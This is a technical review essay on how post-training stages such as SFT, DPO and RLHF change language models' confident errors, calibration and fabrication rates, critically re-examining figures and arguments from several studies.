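A model's average calibration matters less to a user than what happens when the model seems sure. Software that passes doubtful answers to a person will catch an error made at 40% confidence but will let one through at 97%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted these near-certain errors in five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 22,267 questions from two sets, PopQA (about entities in Wikidata) and TriviaQA. Each model gave its single most likely answer, and the researchers computed its confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens:

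$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

A wrong answer counted as confident if $\bar p$ was at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Two annotators checked 500 of them, and 98.6% were real errors rather than faults of the automatic grading. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

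Tuned models also give many more *right* answers with high confidence, so the raw counts overstate the problem. It is fairer to ask what share of a model's confident answers are wrong, which one can work out from the paper's main results:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share of confident answers wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
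| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

By this measure the increase is still large, roughly three to ten times. For Mistral-7B and the two Qwen models, about a quarter of the answers given with near-certainty are false.

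A calibrated model can be wrong more than 5% of the time at this level, because the probability of a whole answer can be lower than its $\bar p$. If a three-token answer has a $\bar p$ of 0.95, the probability of the full string is 0.95³, or 0.86, so a model that is perfectly calibrated about whole answers could still get up to 14% of such answers wrong. This makes the results for Llama and Mistral Nemo less clear-cut than the others.

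### How far to trust the counts

The paper's figures do not agree with each other. Its appendix breaks the results down by question set, and adding the two sets together should give the main results. It doesn't:

| | Main results | Sum of the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B accuracy, base to tuned | 52.3% to 41.6% | 35.8% to 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B confident errors | 97 to 1,366 | 63 to 1,630 |
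| Qwen3-8B accuracy, base to tuned | 45.9% to 37.9% | 41.3% to 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B confident errors | 50 to 1,768 | 92 to 924 |

Tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in one set of figures and raises it by 10 to 12 in the other. The paper gives three different counts of confident errors for the Llama 3.1 base model (38, 23 and 63). For the tuned Mistral-7B, the breakdown lists 8,973 confident right answers and 1,630 confident wrong ones. The paper reports the same two numbers elsewhere for that model after an extra round of DPO, so the breakdown may describe the wrong checkpoint.

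The breakdown still supports the direction of the main finding, as the share of confident answers that are wrong rises from about 1% or less in the base models to between 6% and 15% in the tuned ones. The "10 to 35 times" figure is much less reliable, because Qwen3-8B has the largest increase in the main results but one of the smallest in the breakdown. The paper doesn't show whether tuning made these models more or less accurate.

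Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat template was responsible. They gave the tuned models a bare question with no template and counted again:

| Model | Base, with examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so the prompt matters about as much as the model's weights or more. The weights still matter, because what remains is four to 14 times the base model's count. But these results don't support the paper's conclusion that changes in the weights account for most of the effect.

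That comparison also changed the weights and the prompt together. The paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but according to its appendix, the base model was also given an instruction to answer with only a name, followed by two solved examples. The bare prompt included neither.

### One model, stage by stage

The paper's most useful experiment tests a single model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. The checkpoints are public and all built from Llama 3.1 8B. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain much of the change.

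| Stage | Confident errors | Confident errors, share of all questions | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Share of confident answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 2.79% | 21.29% | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13% |

Every stage adds confident errors, along with several times as many confident right answers. Much of the 13-fold rise in these errors therefore comes from the model becoming more confident overall. Its confidence also became less reliable. As the last column shows, about one in 25 confident answers was wrong at the start, compared with one in seven or eight at the end.

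Errors made up a larger share of the added confidence at each training stage. SFT made the model confident about a net 7.6% more of the questions, and about 12% of that increase consisted of errors. The error share was 17% for DPO and 24% for RLVR. This pattern would be expected if a model first becomes confident about the facts it knows well, so that later training raises its confidence in answers it has more reason to doubt.

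DPO added the most confident errors (363, against 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR). This doesn't show that DPO is the most harmful method in general, because the stages used different data and different amounts of training, and each started from the previous stage's model. RLVR might have had a much larger effect without DPO before it.

### Why the studies disagree about supervised fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues found that SFT was the harmful stage. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it left models fairly well calibrated, while in the Tulu sequence it quadrupled the number of confident errors. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things on models trained in different ways.

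Huang and colleagues also tested Zephyr, a series built on the same Mistral-7B base model that Nakkiran and colleagues used, with similar SFT and DPO stages. The number of confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then jumped to 655 after DPO. It fell after SFT because the model replied in full sentences of about ten tokens or more. A sentence can be worded in many ways, so few answers reached the confidence threshold, an average of 0.95 per token. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the base model made 1,341 confident errors and the SFT model 1,473. This small increase fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that most of the damage in this series came with DPO.

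Length can also push the measure the other way. Suppose a model gives each of two names a 50% chance, picks one, and gives every other token in a 14-token sentence a probability of 1. The sentence's $\bar p$ is $0.5^{1/14}$, or just over 0.95, so the measure treats a 50% guess as near-certain. The DPO version of Zephyr wrote about 41 tokens on average when it was wrong, so some of its 655 confident errors may be guesses of this kind.

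Huang and colleagues try to avoid the length problem by measuring only the first token's entropy, which is how widely the probability is spread across possible tokens. In the Zephyr series, it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. But a model that has learned to answer in sentences often starts with a word like "The", and its confidence in that word is unrelated to its confidence in the fact. First-token entropy is more informative for Tulu, whose answers are short, and it fell at every stage, from 3.63 to 1.94.

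Even with short answers, token probability can rise without the model becoming more confident about the fact. A base model might put 45% on "14 March 1931" and 45% on "March 14, 1931". SFT on consistently formatted examples could move all 90% to one format. That string's probability would double, while the model's confidence in the date stayed at 90%. Huang and colleagues would record an increase in confidence, while Nakkiran and colleagues, who group answers by meaning, would record no change. This shift between formats probably explains some of the effect of SFT in the Tulu sequence, but nobody has yet applied the meaning-based test to those checkpoints to measure how much.

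Zhu and colleagues' result has a different explanation. They looked at single tokens, so answer length played no part, but they trained for three passes on a small set of examples. The theory predicts calibration only while the loss on *new* text is as low as it can easily be, and repeated passes over a small set eventually raise that loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that image classifiers are often overconfident for the same reason, because developers keep training them after this loss has started to rise. This explanation fits two details of Zhu and colleagues' results: calibration got worse with each pass, and on exam questions the model tuned on volunteers' examples was better calibrated than the base model after the first pass, before getting worse.

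The evidence so far suggests that SFT harms calibration modestly when the data are plentiful and varied, and more when a developer trains repeatedly on a small, uniform set. DPO looks worse than SFT in every direct comparison except Zhu and colleagues' test of preference training, which used RLHF with LoRA.

### Is the doubt still there?

Adjusting the temperature can lower a model's average confidence, but users also need to know which confident answers to distrust. Huang and colleagues found that the usual signals do little to identify them. When they asked the tuned Mistral-7B the questions it had confidently answered wrong again, ten times each with some randomness, 68% of the errors persisted. Among confident answers, agreement between samples separated right from wrong with a score of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discarding the least confident fifth of these answers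 raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%.

A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated confident right answers from confident errors with a score of about 0.8. Ten passes of DPO barely changed the score, which in the last layers was 0.81 for the model labelled as base and 0.80 after training. DPO seems to have kept signs of likely error out of the model's outputs without removing them from its activations. The temperature repair suggested something similar for RLHF.

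The researchers also looked for where in the network overconfidence appears. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the difference in logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities) between the top token and the second-ranked token stayed near zero for about the first 85% of the layers and then grew quickly. Huang and colleagues conclude that overconfidence emerges only in the late layers.

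The analysis shows that Mistral-7B settles on its answers late, but it doesn't show that tuning makes late layers overconfident. It included only answers that ended with near-certainty, which guaranteed a large final margin. Right answers followed the same course as wrong ones, and the base model's few confident errors followed the same course as the tuned model's. According to the paper's appendix, tuned models already have much lower entropy than base models halfway through the network.

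When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer was typically the sixth most likely. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, it was typically the 42nd. The model often had some knowledge of the right answer in the TriviaQA cases but gave another answer a higher probability, whereas in the PopQA cases it had little or no such knowledge and was guessing with high confidence.

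### The unbounded margin, and a limit on it

Huang and colleagues blame the shape of the DPO loss. Write $\Delta$ for the difference $\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)$, which measures how far training has moved the winning response ahead of the losing one. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This slope is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so pushing the two responses further apart always lowers the loss. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the slope weakens from −0.05 at the start to about −0.002 when $\Delta$ reaches 40. By the paper's theorem, the gap between the model's top token and the others therefore grows without limit, and the model's entropy goes to zero.

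The first half of the argument is right, but the second doesn't follow. $\Delta$ compares two responses, and it can grow simply because the losing one becomes less likely. Suppose two dates for Solheim's birth each start with a probability of 1%. If training cuts the loser to one in ten billion and leaves the winner at 1%, $\Delta$ rises to 18, but the remaining 99% can still be spread over hundreds of other dates. The proof moves from the margin between responses to the margin between the top two tokens without showing that the first controls the second.

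Like DPO, cross-entropy pushes without limit when the data contain only one answer to a question. It stops short of certainty only because different texts continue in different ways. DPO would also stop if raters disagreed about the same pair. If 70% of them chose one response, the loss would be lowest at a $\Delta$ of about 8.5 with $\beta$ at 0.1. But preference data usually contain each pair only once, so they don't record the disagreement that would limit the margin. The theorem concerns prompts used in training, and the 3,000 preference pairs in these experiments had almost no overlap with the test questions. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether sharpening on one set of prompts spreads to others.

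The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, bounded DPO, puts a ceiling on the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M_{\max})\big)\Big],\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\,e^{-\gamma H/\ln|V|}$$

$H$ is the reference model's entropy at the first token of its answer, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are constants, set to 3.8 and 1 in the main experiments. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches the ceiling, the loss is flat and that pair no longer affects training. The ceiling is lower when the reference model is less certain, which is meant to limit training on questions where that model is guessing.

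In practice the ceiling hardly changes. The tuned Mistral-7B has an average first-token entropy of about 0.9, and the logarithm of its vocabulary size is 10.4, so the typical ceiling is about 3.5 instead of 3.8. In a trial on 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling produced 142, and nine versions of the variable ceiling produced between 138 and 143. A limit seems to help a little, and tying it to uncertainty adds almost nothing.

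The headline result is a 35% reduction in confident errors. It comes from training the tuned Mistral-7B on the same 3,000 pairs for eight passes:

| Passes over the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
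| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

After a single pass, bounded DPO leaves 39 fewer confident errors than standard DPO, a difference of 2.4%. Mistral's released instruct model, which the paper sometimes calls the base model, made about 1,615 confident errors before any of this training, so one pass of standard DPO added very few and one pass of bounded DPO removed very few. Bounded DPO mainly prevents the harm caused by training repeatedly on the same preferences. It leaves most of the existing confident errors in place, and it made no real difference on Qwen3-8B, where standard DPO caused no runaway growth in the margin.

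Raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its reference, is a simpler change with a similar effect. In single-pass runs of standard DPO, confident errors fell from 1,701 with $\beta$ at 0.05 to 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,595 at 0.2. The last count is within two errors of the bounded version's.

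## Do tuned models state more falsehoods than the base models they came from?

A model can become more confident in its errors without making more of them. Whether post-training also adds falsehoods depends on whether one counts false statements or measures the share of claims that are false. Tuned models tend to give more wrong answers than base models to the same plain questions, largely because they answer more often. Some kinds of tuning also seem to put more claims into each answer. Evidence is mixed on whether each claim becomes less likely to be true, except where developers train on narrow data.

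One can write the number of false claims a user receives as a product of three quantities:

$$F = w\times n\times q$$

A tuned model can state more falsehoods than its base model even when a smaller share of its claims are false, because it may answer more questions and make more claims in each answer. Suppose a base model gives a recognisable answer to 60% of questions, with two claims per answer, and 30% of those claims are false. Multiplying these figures gives an average of 0.36 false claims per question. If the tuned model answers 95% of questions, with four claims per answer, and 20% of those claims are false, the average is 0.76, so a user who asks both models the same questions gets about twice as many falsehoods from the tuned one.

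A base model asked when Ingrid Solheim was born may continue with another quiz question, which contains no falsehood. A tuned model may give a date, a birthplace and a university, all wrong, even though tuning removed no information about her. $q$ changes when a model gains or loses knowledge, but it also rises when the model starts attempting harder questions.

### When the model has a text to work from

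The earliest well-known figures by stage concern InstructGPT. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company compared its base model GPT-3 with a version after SFT and with the final InstructGPT models, which had also gone through RLHF. Contractors read responses to customers' prompts and marked whether each contained a hallucination, which here meant made-up information in a task such as summarisation, where the content should come from the prompt. The figures from OpenAI combine several model sizes:

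| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | InstructGPT (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

SFT removed about four-fifths of these hallucinations, but the RLHF models produced them more than twice as often as the SFT models did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the same work, gives a rate of 21% for InstructGPT, which would make the gap larger.

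RLHF may not explain the whole gap. The comparison SFT models were trained for 16 passes over the contractors' example responses. The RLHF models started from separate SFT checkpoints, trained for only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The figures therefore compare two complete training procedures and don't isolate the effect of adding RLHF to a fixed model.

The stages rank differently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The SFT models invented the least when they had a text to work from, but had the lowest TruthfulQA score. RLHF roughly doubled that score, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models leaned towards true but uninformative answers more than GPT-3 did. RLHF therefore partly changed how the models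 responded when they were allowed to decline.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much a response makes up. One prompt in the paper asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The contractor's example response lists only the ingredients. GPT-3 ignored the request and invented the next step of the recipe, baking at 350°. InstructGPT invented the same step, then wrote a list with amounts that the recipe never gives, including eight zucchini and a pound of beef. InstructGPT came closer to doing the task and made up far more, but a yes-or-no label would count one hallucination for each model.

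### Right answers from memory

In 2024, Hong and colleagues compared seven tuned models with the base models they came from, scoring faithfulness to the prompt and factuality separately. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Base model | Tuned version | Change in faithfulness | Change in factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
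| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

The researchers concluded that tuning improves faithfulness but doesn't consistently improve factuality, and suggested a trade-off between the two. The first conclusion fits the table reasonably well, since faithfulness rose in five of the seven models, while factuality rose in four and fell in three. Without Vicuna, factuality fell by about half a point on average. The trade-off is less clear, because only Mistral 7B Instruct and Falcon 7B Instruct gained faithfulness and lost factuality, while three models improved on both.

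Vicuna and Llama 2 7B Chat share a base model, yet their factuality scores differ by nine points, so the choice of tuning data and method can matter more than whether a developer tunes the model. The base model usually matters more than either. Mistral 7B scored 15 points higher than Llama 2 7B before any tuning, and when the researchers grouped models by their results, the groups matched model family more closely than training type.

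The factuality score is also an imperfect count of falsehoods. It averages question answering with tests in which the model judges whether a statement is true, and the models were generally better at judging than at answering. Mistral 7B Instruct lost points on both kinds of task. In the question-answering tests, declining to answer scores no higher than making something up, so a tuned model could lose points by becoming more cautious.

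### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* by sorting responses into right, wrong and avoidant. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, with 15 different phrasings for each task. A typical geography task is to name the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto. Nine of the tuned models (three Llama 2 Chat and six BLOOMz) have a base counterpart with the same size and pretraining data.

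Tuned models gave more right answers than base models, but also many more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. When they didn't answer correctly, they were much more likely than base models to give a wrong answer rather than avoid the question. In the GPT family, avoidance fell steadily from the smallest GPT-3 model to the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003, rose slightly in GPT-3.5 and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family. SFT alone seems enough to produce the effect, since BLOOMz showed it after being fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks without preference training.

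Most of the base models' avoidance was output that didn't amount to an answer, which counts as "avoidant" but isn't evidence of caution. The base models were given plain instructions rather than the few-shot prompts that suit them, and Zhou and colleagues found that some could do easy tasks only with carefully chosen prompts. Few-shot prompts would probably have produced more answers, including some wrong ones, and narrowed the difference from the tuned models. Some tuned models replaced meaningless output with explicit admissions of ignorance, but not consistently enough to offset the general fall in avoidance.

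Replacing irrelevant text with wrong answers can still leave users worse off. Irrelevant text is obviously useless, but the name of a wrong city near Toronto looks like an answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' outputs, participants often accepted wrong answers as right. Such mistakes were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. As questions got harder, the tuned models made more errors but generally did not avoid answering more often.

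### More claims in each answer

Chatbots often answer in paragraphs that contain several claims. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to split each response into factual statements and judge whether each was true. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human annotators 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the subject. The paper reports the share of responses with at least one false statement and the average share of false statements within a response. ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers to all 8,770 questions used, so both rates are higher than in ordinary use.

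The two rates can diverge, as they do for two OpenAI models in the study. Zhou and colleagues list text-davinci-002 as trained with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 as trained with RLHF.

| Subject | Responses with a falsehood, SFT model | Responses with a falsehood, RLHF model | False share of statements, SFT model | False share of statements, RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 34.9% | 46.4% | 15.1% | 14.3% |
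| Finance | 41.5% | 56.0% | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| Science | 30.0% | 43.1% | 9.2% | 12.1% |
| Education | 37.8% | 58.9% | 17.8% | 19.5% |
| Open domain | 44.5% | 70.5% | 25.9% | 25.3% |

The RLHF model was 12 to 26 percentage points more likely than the SFT model to include a falsehood somewhere in its response. Its individual statements were about as reliable, slightly better in three subjects and slightly worse in two, so the gap probably arose because it made more statements. If errors were independent, the open-domain figures would imply about two statements per response for the SFT model and four for the RLHF model. This is a rough estimate because errors tend to cluster. The two models may also differ in more than their final training stage.

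If the SFT model had merely given more responses without any factual statements, both its rates would have been lower. Frequent refusals can lower rates in this way. Li and colleagues warn that Claude 2's fairly low open-domain rates partly reflect how often it said it didn't know enough to answer.

The researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on three kinds of instruction data, with 40,000 examples of each. Training on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT gave the lowest rates of false statements in all five subjects. Training on task-specific exercises, which often demand answers in a fixed format, usually gave the highest. In biomedicine, 25% of statements were false after training on conversations and 32% after training on exercises. The results don't include LLaMA 7B before tuning, so they can be used to rank the datasets but not to tell whether any of them increased falsehoods.

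Filtering the data produced larger differences. Li and colleagues started with a larger pool of instructions, removed those that were easiest or hardest for LLaMA to predict, and kept 40,000. Training on these instead of the original machine-generated set lowered the share of education responses with a falsehood from 67% to 50%. The share of false statements fell only from 31% to 28%, which suggests that the model also produced fewer statements. A more complex set of instructions lowered nine of the ten rates relative to the original, which gives little support to the paper's warning that overly complex instructions increase hallucination. Each subject had only about 200 test questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

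RLHF can also reduce falsehoods when developers choose the preference data for accuracy. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 correct false statements in responses from Alpaca 7B, a LLaMA model tuned on machine-generated instructions, and trained a reward model to prefer the corrected versions. After RLHF, the share of education responses containing a falsehood fell from 79% to 64%, and the share of statements that were false fell from 29% to 26%. The rates for science responses barely changed. The responses became more concise, so part of the improvement again came from making fewer claims. GPT-4 also judged the results and may have favoured a model trained on its own corrections.

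### Training an already tuned model further

The steepest increase comes from a study of financial summaries, *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026). The study's "Base" model is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had already been instruction-tuned, so the study measures how a narrow second round of SFT affects a working assistant.

The first round of financial training used 1,000 synthetic examples in the style of company reports. A second version of the model also trained on 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. Li and Liu gave each model 240 texts to summarise, half of which contained no absolute amounts, and searched the summaries for invented sums of money.

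| Model | Summaries flagged for invented sums, all texts | Summaries flagged, texts without amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| After finance examples | 82.5% | 96.7% |
| After finance examples, questions and calculations | 90.8% | 90.0% |

The abstract gives 98% for the last model, but the results give 90.8%. The texts without sums of money give the cleanest comparison, because any sum in their summaries must be invented. One of these texts said that data-centre revenue had grown by 142%. The original model repeated the figure, while the model trained on finance examples produced revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of 1,038 million dollars. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the finance-trained model's summaries and in none of the original's.

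Li and Liu conclude that training with numbers makes invention worse, but only part of their test supports this. The rate rose from 59% to 95% on the 80 synthetic texts that contained amounts, and stayed the same or fell on the other 160. The results for real company filings are less reliable because the search also flagged amounts that the original model had copied correctly. A lack of arithmetical skill doesn't explain the inventions, though. A separate model trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the original model did so on none.

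Further training can raise the error rate even when it doesn't involve facts or figures. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for a warmer tone. Errors rose by 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 8.4 on TruthfulQA. Before this training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the four tasks tested. The increases were far smaller than in the financial study, but they appeared across all the models and tasks.

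### What a comparison by stage needs to count

None of the main studies separates all three quantities in a comparison that starts from a base model:

| Study | Includes a base model | Separates non-answers from wrong answers | Measures claims within an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Not for the tuning experiments | No | Yes |
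| Li and Liu | No | No | No |

Even Zhou and colleagues' three categories don't fully separate a model's knowledge from how many questions it attempts. A tuned model that attempts more questions will usually attempt harder ones, so its accuracy on attempted questions can fall even if it has lost no knowledge. A fairer test would compare the tuned and base models on the questions that both attempted.

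Fully open model families make such tests possible at each stage, because anyone can run the checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the predecessor of Olmo 3, reports benchmark results for successive post-training stages and finds that RLVR improved them at both model sizes it discusses. But accuracy scores alone can't show whether falsehoods became rarer, because a later checkpoint that declines fewer questions can score higher and still state more falsehoods, like the invented tuned model B.

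The number of confident errors in Tulu 3 rose at every training stage. This count leaves out wrong answers given with less confidence, so it can't show whether the total number of wrong answers also rose.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how models choose between risky options, reports that the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct started from the SFT version of the reasoning model, Olmo 3 7B Think. Comparing it with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT, one of them on reasoning data. The choice of base checkpoint also matters, because in the results of Ettinger and colleagues, all nine benchmark scores listed for the 7B model rose between the end of the first pretraining stage and the end of the second.

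## Why can supervised fine-tuning increase fabrication?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can lead a model to state more falsehoods even though most of the example answers it uses are true. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The first is imitation. When the example answers contain facts the model lacks, it learns to supply details of that kind whether or not it knows them. This should cause errors mostly on questions the model could never answer. The second is interference, in which storing new facts damages facts the model had already learned, so answers that were right before SFT should become wrong.

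### Learning to answer without knowing

In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman of OpenAI argued that supervised learning is not enough to prevent hallucination and that RLHF can help. Goldberg (2023) restated the argument in more detail and extended it that same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

Suppose the SFT data include Ingrid Solheim's birthday. If the base model retained the date from her obituary, training teaches it to answer questions from facts it has stored. If it wasn't trained on the obituary, it can lower its loss by memorising this one date, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions, or by learning to give a precise date whenever somebody asks for a stranger's birthday. The second habit carries over to new questions, and Goldberg describes it as teaching the model to lie. Developers can't easily prevent it because they don't know which facts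 the model has stored.

Goldberg saw the same problem in training an open model on the answers of a commercial one. The two models know different facts, so the open model learns to make up some answers, and it may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

One reader of Goldberg's notes objected that hallucinations dropped after SFT in OpenAI's InstructGPT results. Those results came from tasks where the prompt supplies the content, so they don't conflict with his argument, which concerns only questions that a model must answer from memory. Others objected that updating all of a model's weights amounts to more pretraining, so the model should simply learn the new facts. This is a better objection, because SFT and pretraining use the same loss, and only experiments can show whether learning the new facts also increases fabrication.

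### What a model says when it has no idea

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested imitation by changing only the answers attached to questions that the base model couldn't answer. They reasoned that a model with no useful link between a question and its answer can still lower its loss by making a good blind guess:

$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

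$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the answer attached to example $i$, and $P$ is a single distribution over answers that the model uses for every unfamiliar example. The $P$ that minimises the SFT loss matches the mix of answers in those examples. The hypothesis is that the tuned model falls back on this mix whenever it can't answer a question.

The researchers tuned two Llama 2 7B models on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. In the first model's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second model's, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were still evenly spread. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four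 letters, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

Trivia questions gave the same pattern. A model tuned on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as familiarity fell, instead of a wrong answer. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" replies to randomly chosen questions, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions alike.

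Reward models can have the same problem. If a reward model is trained on unfamiliar claims with high scores, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, and reinforcement learning then encourages fabrication. Kang and colleagues address this by training the reward model on responses sampled from its own base model. The unfamiliar claims in those responses are mostly false, so they mostly get low scores. In biographies, 47% of the facts were true after SFT, 53% after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model and 64% with this "conservative" reward model. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

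These experiments show that the fine-tuning examples determine how a model responds when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, but they don't show that SFT increases the number of wrong answers. A base model prompted with solved examples also answers every trivia question, whether or not it has the relevant knowledge.

### Ignoring the name in the question

Imitation can also cause errors on questions the model could have answered. When asked for someone's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about that person or take a shortcut and name a common occupation such as "actor". In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts strengthens the shortcut.

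The choice of facts used for fine-tuning can affect accuracy even when the model has seen all of them during pretraining. In a simulation of this case, a few subjects appeared very often in the pretraining data and most appeared rarely. Tuning on the most common subjects gave about 10% higher accuracy than tuning on the rarest. The gap widened when the pretraining data were more uneven and shrank with longer pretraining.

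Their explanation concerns attention, the set of weights that determines how much each input token contributes to the next prediction. In a transformer with a single layer, they define how well the model has stored a fact as its salience:

$$S(s,r,a)=\phi(a)^{\top}W_V\,\phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ the type of fact and $a$ the right answer. $\phi$ turns a token into a vector, and the matrix $W_V$ stores what the model has memorised, so the salience $S$ is the score that the subject's name alone gives to the right answer. In this construction, the model answers wrongly once its attention to the name falls to $d/S$ or below, where $d$ is a constant. If $d$ is 1, the model gets a fact with a salience of 10 wrong once attention falls to 10%, but a fact with a salience of 2 wrong once it falls to 50%.

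Fine-tuning on low-salience facts shifts attention from the subject's name to the rest of the question, while fine-tuning on high-salience facts shifts it back. The value matrix $W_V$ need not change, so the model can still store a fact that it no longer gives as its answer.

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B behaved as the theory predicts. Tuning on the better-known half of the facts beat tuning on the less-known half by 7% on MMLU, 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata. Tuning on the better-known half alone worked as well as tuning on the full dataset.

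### What happens when the model does learn the new facts

The most detailed study of new facts in SFT is by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They had to establish what the model knew before tuning it. For each EntityQuestions item, they gave PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, ten different prompts with four solved examples each. Under each prompt they recorded the model's single most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

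| Category | How the base model did | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer right under every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer right under some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never right, but some random samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

The researchers kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of Unknown facts in it. They measured accuracy when the model did best on a separate development set, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, and again after 50 passes, when it had memorised every example.

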